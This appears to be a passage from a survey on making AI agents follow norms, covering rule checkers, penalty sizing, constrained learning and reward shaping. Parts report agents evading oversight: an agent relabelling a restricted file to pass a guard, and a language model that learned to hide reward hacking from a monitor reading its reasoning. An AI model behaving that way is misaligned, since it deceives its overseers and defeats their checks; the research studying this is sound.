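Each of these rules depends on how well its conditions are written. The rule about pouring lists the things that may get wet, such as houseplants, and the robot may not pour water onto anything else. In the tests with programs, a rule can search the text of the code for a command that deletes files, but it would miss a program that deletes them in a way nobody thought to list. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, since overtaken by newer models, write the rules. These rules caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of eight driving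 scenarios, while the hand-written ones prevented them in all eight.

A list of prohibitions allows anything its author forgot to prohibit. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype called AgenticRei that does the opposite and refuses everything that no rule permits. It intercepts each use of a tool and each message to another agent, and reduces it to who is doing what to which resource. A logic engine then decides, usually in under 10 milliseconds, and any error also results in a refusal. This approach blocks harmful actions that the author of the rules forgot, but it also blocks harmless ones that nobody listed, such as giving a customer a clean spoon.

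People often complain that hard constraints leave no room for exceptions, and AgenticRei partly addresses this by letting rules have priorities. A permission for spoons could then override the ban on going to the front. In one of its examples, a permission for agents with approval from a named compliance office overrides a ban on exporting a regulated dataset. Rules can also refer to whole categories, so a ban on reading protected health information applies to genetic test results as soon as someone classifies them as such. These features help with exceptions that someone has foreseen. For unforeseen exceptions, AgentSpec's option of asking a person is more useful, although it is slow if the agent has to ask about everything.

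Some exceptions are too urgent for that, such as when a customer is choking and needs water immediately. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) argues that an agent may have to deviate from a policy to achieve a high-stakes goal, and lets it weigh the penalty for doing so. This deliberately gives up the guarantee, since the agent can break the rule whenever it judges the stakes high enough.

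AgenticRei also handles duties that follow from an action. It can permit an agent to install software on condition that the agent notifies the head of security, and it can waive a duty in specified cases. But it can only block actions, not force the agent to act, so it can detect a missed duty but not prevent it. It records the duty, tells the agent about it and raises an alarm if the agent misses the deadline.

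### What the checker believes

A checker can apply a correct rule to a false record. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with a planning agent that holds a restricted file. The file may not leave the agent's organisation without approval or an authorised clean-up of its contents. A specialist inside the organisation can do the job, but an outside one often pays more.

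One guard checked the file's current label. It let through 22 violations in 384 runs, all of them in the 96 runs where an ordinary change, such as relabelling, could make the file look unrestricted. In one of these runs, the agent recognised that the rules blocked the outside route, so it relabelled the file and sent it, though nobody had told it to look for a loophole. A guard that checked the original restriction and a record of genuine approvals let through no violations in 384 runs. The first guard's mistake is like that of a clerk at the counter who reads the number on the customer's ticket, which the customer can alter, instead of the number in the clerk's records.

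An agent can still finish its task after a guard blocks an action. The better guard stepped in during 51 runs, and in 44 of them the agent went on to finish the task in a permitted way. A detailed written rule with no guard also led to zero violations, so the experiment is better evidence of how guards fail than of whether these agents needed one.

### Correcting an agent that is already trained

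A new norm may appear after an agent has been trained. Retraining takes time, and a checker that looks only at the next action may let the agent reach a dead end. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, correct the agent's policy while it is in use, changing it as little as possible.

The method needs a model of how actions change the world and the agent's ranking of its actions in each state, which some learning algorithms produce anyway. At each step, a logic program compares the possible plans for the next few steps and selects the one with the smallest total penalty for norm violations in the worst case. If several plans tie, it selects the one closest to the agent's own ranking. The agent takes the first step of that plan, and the program calculates again.

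In a small gardening game, the fastest route an agent has learned to a target runs over a plant. After the designer adds a norm against killing living things, the agent can avoid the plant by planning just two steps ahead. A frog is harder to avoid because it moves unpredictably. Planning for the worst case protects the frog, but the agent may never reach the target. Adam and Eiter therefore also offer a version that weighs the expected reward against the penalties and accepts some risk to the frog.

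The horizon is short because planning for every possible future quickly becomes infeasible. A two-step plan can't account for an action that makes a violation unavoidable on the third step. Neufeld and colleagues add that the method handles only norms that apply at every moment, such as "do not kill". It cannot represent a duty with a deadline, such as paying before leaving.

### After a breach

Hard constraints give an agent little guidance once it has broken the norm. A shield chooses actions that keep the system inside its safe set, but a sensor failure or a shove past the yellow line can put a robot outside it. No available action then counts as safe, even though stepping back is clearly better than staying. Full-compliance specifications have the same difficulty with contrary-to-duty obligations.

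Adam and Eiter's method copes better because it minimises norm violations. If every plan breaks the norm at least once, it still selects a plan with one violation over a plan with five. Neufeld takes a similar approach with the Normative Supervisor, a module that translates the agent's situation into a logic of obligations and recommends actions that comply as far as possible. Both can guide an agent after a breach because they don't require perfect compliance.

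### Agents that don't run the constraint

Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that every agent obeys the law, and they leave open what happens if some don't. The robot that keeps right, for example, relies on oncoming robots doing the same. This gap is serious in a group of programs with different owners. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that when each agent has its own designer, some designers might consider a law irrational to follow.

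The usual answer is to build the constraint into the environment, as electronic institutions do. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested this in a simulated settlement where a central ledger accepts or refuses every attempted act according to the actual state of the world. They changed the inhabitants drastically, for example by replacing their software with a language model or by feeding them false reports. Trusting the false reports led inhabitants to make 5,455 impossible attempts, and the ledger refused them all. The false reports still wasted roughly 900 actions a week in each affected run, but no invalid act entered the settlement's history.

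None of these inhabitants was looking for a way around the ledger, so the experiment provides little evidence about a capable agent that tries to evade it. The approach also depends on the environment controlling every act that matters. For example, a shop can make its ordering system ignore anyone whose number hasn't been called, but it can't use that system to stop a visiting robot from rolling to the front and blocking the counter.

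## How large must a penalty be, and what does it teach?

Penalties in training can discourage acts that no program can intercept. For example, a shop's ordering system can't stop a visiting robot from blocking the counter, but the robot's designer can penalise it for doing so during training. The designer has to choose the size of the penalty, and one that is too small doesn't change the best policy.

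### The smallest penalty that works

At the counter, a penalty P that immediately follows every jump makes the agent wait only if it exceeds 2.8 points, because jumping is worth 10 points and waiting 7.2. A penalty of 2.7 points doesn't change how often the agent jumps. A penalty of 3 makes it wait, and raising the penalty to 50 has no further effect.

Detection is rarely certain. If the system catches a fraction d of jumps, the expected penalty is d × P, so P must exceed 2.8/d. That is 5.6 points if the system catches half the jumps, 28 if it catches a tenth, and 280 if it catches one in a hundred. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, applies the same reasoning to AI models that carry out tasks under an imperfect monitor. When breaking a safety rule brings more expected reward than respecting it, even after penalties, training can favour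 treating the rule as an obstacle to get around.

False alarms raise the threshold further. If the system also penalises a fraction f of the agents that waited, waiting is worth 7.2 − f × P, and the penalty must exceed 2.8/(d − f). For example, when the system catches half of the jumpers and wrongly penalises a tenth of those that waited, the threshold is 7 points. If it penalises both groups equally often, no penalty is large enough.

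A large penalty can make up for poor detection on average, but an agent that learns by trial and error has to experience the penalty before it responds to it. Suppose the system catches 1% of jumps and the penalty is 300 points. Jumping is then worth 10 − 3 = 7 points on average, so the agent should wait. But it will jump about 100 times before the first penalty, and until then its estimate for jumping stays near 10. A common learning rule moves the estimate a fixed fraction, say a tenth, of the way towards each new result. The first penalty makes the result −290, which lowers the estimate from 10 to −20, and the agent starts to wait.

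The agent still jumps occasionally to explore, and every jump that the system misses pulls the estimate back up. After 23 such jumps the estimate is above 7.2 again, and the system has a 79% chance of missing all 23. The agent then usually goes back to jumping until the next penalty. A smaller learning step reduces these swings but slows learning. Penalties that arrive long after the act are even harder to learn from.

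### Capping violations instead of pricing them

All of these thresholds depend on the gap of 2.8 points, which the designer of a real agent seldom knows. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets a cap on the rate of violations, such as jumping on at most 5% of visits. The learning program then looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that stay within the cap. The usual method still relies on a penalty, but it adjusts the penalty during training:

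P_new = max(0, P + η × (v − c))

Here v is the violation rate in the latest round, c is the cap, and η is a step size. The penalty rises when the violation rate is above the cap and falls when it is below.

In the counter example, suppose the step size is 1, the cap is 5%, the agent makes one visit per round, and the penalty starts at zero. The agent jumps every time at first, so the penalty rises by 0.95 a round, to 0.95, 1.90 and 2.85. That is above the threshold, so the agent waits, and the penalty falls by 0.05 a round. When it reaches 2.75, the agent jumps again and the penalty rises to 3.70. The agent then waits 19 rounds before the next jump, so it jumps once every 20 rounds, which is exactly the 5% cap. If the prize for jumping rises to 15 points on a busy day, the penalty climbs past the new threshold of 7.8 without the designer adjusting it.

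The method also has drawbacks. The agent has to break the norm during training for the penalty to reach the right size. The cap applies to an average, so the agent can stay within it by waiting its turn all week and jumping the line on Saturday, when the line is longest. And the program can count only the violations it detects. If it misses half of them, a cap of 5% allows a true rate of 10%.

A cap of zero can make the agent too cautious, even for a norm that nobody should ever break. With c = 0, the formula can only raise the penalty. If the agent sometimes violates the norm by accident, the penalty keeps growing until the agent avoids every situation in which an accident could happen.

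### Why designers penalise violations instead of rewarding compliance

The normative restraining bolt, named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, combines the automata that track violation conditions with a fixed penalty for each norm. In the 2024 version of the merchant game, Neufeld and colleagues used trial and error to set the penalties at 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for not handing over the goods to attackers.

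The original restraining bolt rewarded the agent for satisfying its rules instead of penalising violations, which gives the agent a reason to linger wherever a conditional norm isn't in force. Neufeld and colleagues give an example in which no reward is both large enough to deter violations and small enough not to encourage lingering.

In the example, a merchant stands in a dangerous area, with a rock, a tree and the market ahead. Collecting ore or wood brings 50 points, and selling it brings another 100. The norm forbids taking wood from trees, and the merchant receives r points for every step at which it complies. The discount factor is 0.9. The merchant has three plausible plans:

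- It can take only the ore and sell it, which earns r at each of ten steps.
- It can also take the wood. This adds 50 points at step 4 and 100 at step 10, but costs it the payment r at step 4.
- It can stay where it is and keep making hopeless attempts to escape. After 15 attempts the game ends with a loss of 50 points, but by then the merchant has received r fifteen times.

For the merchant to leave the wood alone, r must exceed 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶ = 103.1. For it to leave the dangerous area, the five extra rewards for staying must be worth less than the trip. Discounted to the start, those rewards come to about 1.43r. The trip is worth 85.7 points, of which 75.4 come from the ore and 10.3 from avoiding the loss at the end, so r must be below 85.7/1.43, or about 60. A reward of 80 is therefore too small to protect the wood and too large to make the merchant leave the area. A different discount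 factor could change this result, but the designer may already have tuned it for the original task.

A penalty has no such upper limit. An agent that breaks no norm gets nothing extra for lingering, so any penalty above 103.1 for felling the tree makes the merchant take the ore and go to market.

A penalised agent can still stall if its task requires a violation. In Neufeld and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a merchant agent could reach the market only by going through a dangerous area. When its only norm was a ban on dangerous areas, the agent circled near its home until time ran out.

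### From a ranking of norms to a set of penalties

Setting penalties by trial and error is awkward when there are several norms, because raising the penalty for one can cause violations of another. In the 2025 version, the ordered normative restraining bolt, the designer ranks the norms and the method calculates the penalties from the ranking.

The calculation treats the task and each norm as separate objectives. It first finds the policies that would be best under some combination of penalties and records each policy's expected reward and expected norm violations. From these it selects the policy that comes first under the strict ranking. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds the smallest penalties under which the selected policy beats all the others.

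For a merchant that had to reach the market before sunset and, less importantly, avoid dangerous areas, the method set penalties of 15.5 points for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The larger penalty for the less important norm is reasonable, because a penalty has to outweigh what the agent would gain from a violation, however important the norm is. The merchant already had a reason to reach the market, where it sells its goods, while one of the dangerous areas lay on a route with more resources.

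The same norm can also need different penalties in different settings. When the merchant had to keep moving towards the market, and the other norm was to hand over its goods when attacked, the penalties needed to be only 2.9 points for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for keeping the goods. The hand-picked values of 5 and 120 were therefore nearly twice as large as necessary, though this did no harm in that game.

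Neufeld and colleagues prove that if the norms don't conflict, a policy that complies as well as possible minimises violations of every norm. The theorem uses a discounted count, in which a violation ten steps from now counts as 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of one today. Delaying a violation therefore lowers the count, even if the agent still commits it.

The program also keeps separate estimates for each norm, so a designer can switch a norm on or off without retraining the agent. In one test, the merchant was banned from taking wood from trees, but from step 15 on it was permitted to do so if it was carrying none. It left the first tree alone, took wood from the second after the permission took effect, and obeyed the ban from then on.

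The main drawback is that calculating the penalties takes a lot of time and memory. Finding them for the sunset norm and the danger norm in a small game took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory. In the worst case, the number of policies to compare is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With 4 actions and 15 states, that is about a billion policies. A norm whose automaton has two states doubles the 15 states to 30, which raises the number of policies to about a billion billion.

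Strict rankings would cause trouble even with unlimited computing power. Neufeld and colleagues' 2026 paper describes a self-driving car that never leaves the garage, and some invented numbers show how large its penalty for a collision would have to be. Suppose a trip is worth 10 points and carries a one-in-a-million risk of a collision. The car will make the trip as long as the penalty is below 10 million points. Under a strict ranking, the car must follow the policy with the fewest collisions, which is to stay parked, so the penalty has to be above 10 million. A safer car would still stay in the garage, because if the risk fell to one in a billion, the penalty needed to enforce the ranking would rise to over 10 billion points.

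### Searching for penalties in Pac-Man

The 2026 version searches for the penalties instead of calculating them. It trains agents under many combinations of penalties, lets them play, and keeps the combination that scores best on a rule the designer has written. The agents use neural networks instead of tables of values, so they can handle far more states than the merchant could.

Neufeld and colleagues tested it on Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while two ghosts wander around. Touching a ghost normally loses the game, but after Pac-Man eats one of two power pellets, the ghosts become edible for a while and are worth 200 points each. Eating ghosts can earn up to 800 of the maximum 1,795 points, so following a norm against it means giving up as much as 45% of the maximum score.

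For each set of norms, the search covered 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000 points. The researchers trained five agents on each combination and had each agent play 1,000 games. The scoring rule gave a weight of 1 to the game score, 10 to compliance with a lower norm and 100 to compliance with a higher one, each measured as a share of its maximum. A gain of one percentage point on the higher norm could therefore offset a loss of up to ten on the lower one. When the researchers compared weights, those closer to a strict ranking led to slightly fewer violations of the higher norm but many more of the lower one.

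This search needs far less memory than the 2025 calculation, but it needs a lot of training. Training one agent for 20 million steps took about five hours on a single processor core, so a search with 500 such agents takes around 2,500 core-hours. The researchers expect larger sets of norms to need only modestly more trials, but the largest set they tested had three norms.

They used two standard learning algorithms. DQN estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate, while PPO adjusts the policy directly in small steps. The table shows averages over 20 agents that each played 10,000 games. For agents without norms, it includes all the ghosts they ate.

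| Norms | Algorithm | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Eat no ghosts | DQN | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Eat no ghosts | PPO | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Eat no ghosts except blue ones | DQN | 0.05 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Eat no ghosts except blue ones | PPO | 0.02 | 88% | 963 |
| Eat no ghosts, but eat one before reaching 100 points | DQN | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
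| Eat no ghosts, but eat one before reaching 100 points | PPO | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |

With a single norm, the penalties worked very well. DQN agents went from eating 3.71 ghosts a game to eating fewer than one per hundred games. Their score fell by about 620 points, but the ghosts they gave up had been worth about 740, and they won more games than before. The score therefore fell because they followed the norm, not because they played badly. In results that Neufeld and colleagues cite for comparison, agents using Adam and Eiter's planning method still ate 0.19 ghosts a game, although the penalised agents needed more training.

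As the penalty for eating a ghost rose, violations and scores both fell and then levelled off. The search selected a penalty of 1,637 points, more than eight times what a ghost is worth. The exact number hardly matters once violations and scores have levelled off, so a designer with only one norm can simply guess high.

A penalty can discourage acts that the norm allows, such as eating blue ghosts. DQN agents ate about 1.9 blue ghosts a game, roughly as many as agents without norms. PPO agents ate only 0.73, compared with 1.8 without norms. The researchers think that PPO had more difficulty telling blue ghosts from forbidden ones. An agent that can't distinguish a permitted act from a forbidden one learns to avoid both. In the NormGym tests, some learners trained with penalties failed at their tasks altogether.

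Conflicting norms were much harder. The norm to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points ranked above the norm to eat none, so Pac-Man's best option was to eat exactly one ghost early on. PPO came close, averaging 1.03 ghosts a game and missing the 100-point deadline in fewer than 4% of games. DQN won only 18% of its games. It missed the deadline in 41% of all games and ate a ghost in at most 9%. In the rest, at least half of the total, it avoided both penalties by making so little progress that it never reached 100 points, much like the merchant that circled its home.

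The conflict may not be the only cause, because DQN was trained with penalties that the search had chosen using PPO, a different algorithm. When the researchers added a third norm, to pause for one turn after eating a ghost, DQN won 77% of its games and never broke the new norm. The paper doesn't explain this recovery. The results suggest that a good set of penalties depends on the learning algorithm as well as on the norms and the game.

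### When the other agents learn too

Pac-Man is the only learner in these experiments, since the ghosts move at random. If the ghosts could learn, they could exploit the norm against eating them. A ghost should normally run away after Pac-Man eats a power pellet, but if Pac-Man loses 1,637 points for eating a ghost, the ghost could block a corridor instead. The penalty would then hurt Pac-Man's performance far more than it did when the search selected it.

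In a queue of learners, whether a penalty is large enough can also depend on what the other agents do. Suppose that four agents each face a 3-point penalty for jumping, that each jumper delays a waiting agent by one step, and that the clerk serves several jumpers in random order. If the other three agents wait, the fourth gets 10 − 3 = 7 by jumping and 7.2 by waiting, so it should wait. If the other three jump, the fourth gets 8 × 0.9⁴ = 5.2 by waiting and an average of 8.6 − 3 = 5.6 by jumping, so it should jump.

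With the same penalty, the group can therefore settle into an orderly queue or a free-for-all, depending on what the agents learn early on. All four do worse in the free-for-all, but none can gain by being the only one to wait. If even one agent jumps the queue, jumping becomes the better choice for the others by 0.02 points, and learning agents all jump occasionally to explore. Only a penalty above about 3.35 makes waiting best whatever the others do. A designer who tested one agent among others that wait would have found a threshold of 2.8 and wrongly concluded that a penalty of 3 was enough.

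Choosing penalties also takes more computation when there are several agents. The 2025 calculation assumes that the environment behaves the same way whatever penalties the designer chooses, which is false if other agents respond to the penalties. A search like the one for Pac-Man could still work, but it would have to retrain the whole group for every combination of penalties. If ten agents with different owners each had their own penalties for three norms, the search would have to cover 30 numbers instead of three, and no single designer would control them all.

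### Penalising only what is visible

An agent can lower its expected penalty by breaking the norm less often or by making its violations harder to detect. Suppose the system catches half of all jumps and the penalty is 6 points. Jumping is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so the agent waits. If it finds a way to jump that the system catches only 40% of the time, jumping is worth 7.6 and the agent stops waiting. Baum argues that further training can make a model less safe because the model may get better at evading the monitor.

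Google saw something similar in a language model. Such models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to this written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

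Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. If the 26% rise fairly measures how many shortcuts the model took, it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the model's reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty had caused the drop in mentions. Similarly, if a shop penalised customers for saying they were about to push in, fewer would say so, and the clerk would lose a useful warning. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs.

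A penalty that isn't aimed at shortcuts may also teach a model to hide them. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with openly available models. Some of these experiments used a KL penalty, a common method that penalises a model for drifting too far from the probabilities the original model gave to each piece of text. These models still learned to hack, but their written reasoning misleadingly described an honest attempt to solve the problem, possibly because the original model would seldom have written about cheating, so an open admission was penalised more than a false account.

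## Can reward shaping make an agent follow a norm?

A designer can reward an agent for steps towards compliance, such as joining the queue, instead of penalising violations. Researchers use "reward shaping" to mean both ordinary bonuses like this, which can change the agent's best policy, and potential-based shaping, which can't. At the counter, the agent's best policy is to jump the queue, so of the two, only an ordinary bonus could make queuing the best policy.

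### Bonuses that an agent can collect forever

Suppose the designer pays 5 points whenever the agent joins the queue. Joining and then waiting for the clerk is worth 5 + 7.2 = 12.2 points, which beats the 10 for jumping. But the agent can do better still by stepping out of the queue and back in. It then collects the bonus every second step, which is worth

5 + 0.9² × 5 + 0.9⁴ × 5 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 26.3

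This agent never jumps the queue, but it never gets any food either.

A smaller bonus doesn't help. The bonus has to be above 2.8 points to make waiting better than jumping, but once it exceeds about 1.7 points, stepping in and out becomes better than waiting for the clerk. The designer could pay the bonus only once per visit, but then the system has to record whether the agent has already received it.

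Real learning programs do this too. Klassen (2016), in the talk *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained an agent in 1998 to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

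The agent could collect points by circling because it gained them on the way towards the goal and lost none on the way back. To prevent this in tasks without discounting, the added rewards around any loop must sum to zero (course slides, Brown University, 2024).

Potential-based shaping extends the rule to tasks with discounting. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

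F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on until only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent can't choose its starting state, so every plan gains or loses the same amount and the best plan doesn't change. If a visit ends, its final state must have a potential of zero, or its leftover potential would act as an ordinary bonus.

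In the counter example, the designer might give the queue a potential of 5 and every other state a potential of 0. Joining the queue then adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points, and leaving it, whether for the clerk or for the door, takes away 5 points one step later. Waiting is therefore worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (8 − 5) = 7.2, as before. Stepping in and out is worth nothing, and jumping is still worth 10, so the agent jumps. A potential of 500 would make no difference, because the agent would gain 450 points on joining and lose the same amount, after discounting, on leaving.

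Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this in general for a single agent. Potential-based shaping leaves the set of best policies unchanged. They also proved that no other form of added reward does this in every task, so a designer who uses another form has to know something about the task to be sure that the best policies stay the same.

This guarantee is valuable when the task's rewards are already right, but a norm that lowers the agent's total reward needs a different best policy, which potential-based shaping cannot provide. Shaping can only help an agent learn a norm that already earns it the most reward. Suppose the other customers turn away 40% of jumpers. Jumping is then worth 6 points and waiting 7.2, but a learner whose first few jumps succeed may take a while to discover that waiting is better. A potential on the queue gets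 it to try waiting sooner.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent*, explains why the effect is limited to learning. For several common algorithms, adding potential-based rewards has the same effect as adding each state's potential to the agent's initial value estimates, which the agent later corrects through experience.

A very good potential can even help the agent learn more quickly to break the norm. Klassen notes that learning becomes easy if each state's potential equals the most an agent can earn from there. At the original counter, these potentials are 10 for the starting state and 8 for the queue. Jumping then brings 10 − 10 = 0 points, and joining the queue brings 0.9 × 8 − 10 = −2.8, because the agent takes the whole loss from waiting as soon as it joins.

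How much time this saves depends on the task. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tested the method on a humanoid robot in 2023, found that it sped up learning only marginally. Its main advantage over other added rewards was that its results depended less on the exact size of the rewards.

### Which convention a group settles on

When several agents learn together, there may be no single best policy, so researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, however many agents receive it. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the extra rewards cancel for each agent as they would if it were learning alone, so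 its best response stays the same.

But a group may have several equilibria, and shaping can influence which one it reaches. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe option worth 9 points and a risky one. If it takes the risk, both agents earn 10 points when they pick the same action and lose 10 when they don't. Playing safe is an equilibrium, and so is coordinating on either action.

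The researchers repeated each experiment 100 times. Without shaping, the agents reached the 10-point outcome 72% of the time. With a potential that favoured coordination, they always reached it. With a potential that favoured mismatched actions, they never reached it. They played safe instead of mismatching, because mismatching isn't an equilibrium and potential-based shaping can't make it one. An ordinary bonus could make it one. When the researchers added 30 points for reaching the mismatched state, the agents learned to go there, even though the game itself deducted 10 points for it.

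This matters for conventions such as which side of the road to drive on. Keeping left and keeping right are both equilibria, since each driver does best by doing what the others do. If all the drivers are still learning, a potential that favours the right can lead more of them to keep right early on, which gives the rest a reason to do the same. In a city where everyone already keeps left, a single car with that potential will still learn to keep left, though probably more slowly.

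The same applies to the four agents that each faced a 3-point penalty for jumping the queue and could end up in either an orderly queue or a free-for-all. A potential on the queue could make them more likely to settle into the orderly queue. Without the penalty, each agent would gain by jumping, so an orderly queue isn't an equilibrium and no potential can sustain it.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that these proofs assume fixed potentials. Suppose an agent gains 4.5 points for joining the queue when its potential is 5. If the potential falls to 2 while the agent is in the queue, the agent loses only 2 points on leaving. They fix this by subtracting the potential that applied when the agent arrived.

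### Rewards that depend on other agents

A designer who wants an agent to follow a norm that lowers the agent's own reward has to change what the agent maximises. The designer can penalise each violation, but must then define what counts as a violation. Another option is to make the agent's reward depend on how well others do.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula for this from economics. In a group of N agents, agent i receives

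Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where rᵢ is its own reward and each sum runs over the other agents j. The α term is a loss for having less than others, which the researchers compare to envy. The β term is a loss for having more, which they compare to guilt. In games where rewards arrive at different times, the agents compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

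If the agent at the counter jumps the queue, it has 10 points while everyone behind it has none, so guilt subtracts 10β from its reward at that moment. If we count only that moment, any β above 0.28 makes jumping worth less than waiting. The designer doesn't have to define queue-jumping, but the agent has to observe everybody's rewards, which a shop can't easily supply. The formula also penalises fair advantages, since a customer who has waited properly loses points for getting a meal before the people behind.

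Hughes and colleagues tested five agents in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if somebody removes waste from a distant river, and an agent can't pick apples while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are left nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. Picking an apple earns 1 point. In both games, an agent can also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points. Ordinary self-interested learners did badly in both games.

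Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five agents with the guilt term, two regularly cleaned the river and the group collected many apples. Cleaning is the quickest way for such an agent to reduce its advantage, since it produces apples for the others. But most of the group needed the guilt term, because selfish agents could exploit the ones that cleaned. Envy didn't help, because fining an agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

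In Harvest, by contrast, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. It fined the agents that took too many apples, and they learned to hold back. This comes close to a social norm, because an agent in the group punishes overharvesting even though nobody wrote a rule against it. However, each fine destroyed 51 points, and the group lost much of its gain this way. In both games, the benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the extra rewards.

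### Moral rewards, from simple learners to language models

Other researchers derive the added reward from a moral principle. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), gave simple learners several such rewards and paired them in repeated games. One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

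In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) then used the method to train Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, over 1,000 episodes of the Prisoner's Dilemma. One reward applied a rule by deducting 3 points when the model defected against a partner that had cooperated. Another, utilitarian reward equalled the sum of both players' points.

These rewards can lead to different behaviour. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with none. If a designer subtracts the 3-point penalty from the game's own points, defecting against a cooperator brings only 1 point, less than the 3 for cooperating. The penalty doesn't protect partners that defect, so the agent can defect against them in return. With the utilitarian reward, cooperating is best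 even against a defector, because the two players then get 4 points between them instead of 2, so a selfish partner can exploit the agent indefinitely.

The utilitarian reward also becomes harder to learn from as a group grows. Each player's choice has a large effect on the total when there are two players, but with a hundred, most of the variation comes from the other 99, so an agent may receive a high reward even when it does nothing. Hughes and colleagues give this as one reason not to train agents on the group's total reward.

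In the 2024 experiments, moral rewards also made models unlearn a selfish strategy from earlier training, and some of the new behaviour carried over to four other games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that these games are too similar to the training game to show whether the model learned a general principle. It also criticises the method for rewarding only the final choice, and uses reinforcement learning to train the model's moral reasoning as well.

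Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on worked examples instead of by trial and error. They wrote one formula for a selfish player and another for a moral one, calculated each player's best choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the players move in turn, and trained the model to imitate those choices. Their moral player, which economists call *homo moralis*, gives some weight to what would happen if the other player acted the same way. A similar question, what would happen if everyone did it, best predicted people's verdicts on cutting in line.

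*Pedagogical Games* (2026) provides the best evidence so far that moral rewards can carry over to very different situations. It trained a language model only on games described in numbers, with no moral language, and then tested it in interactive settings with unrelated content. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%. This happened only when the training used repeated public goods games, in which several players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. Two-player reciprocity games didn't produce the improvement, which suggests that the Prisoner's Dilemma was a poor choice for teaching general behaviour. The training games also had to match the model's ability.

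Moral training can leave a model vulnerable to selfish partners, as *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work. One protection is to let agents choose their partners. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) tested partner choice in mixed populations and found that some kinds of moral agents could steer selfish ones towards cooperation.

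### Learning from messages and hints

The designer sets all of these rewards, but people also learn norms from warnings and cold looks. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) turns such reactions into rewards for agents in a system called Nest.

The simulation modelled a pandemic among 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start. The agents moved between home, a park, a café and a vaccination clinic, and a norm prohibited infected agents from staying in public places. Healthy agents could respond to a violation in three ways. A sanction forced the offender into quarantine at home. A "tell" was a message explaining what sanction would follow. A "hint" was a sign of disapproval, such as coldness, from which the offender had to infer the norm. Agents could also learn from reactions to others in the same place.

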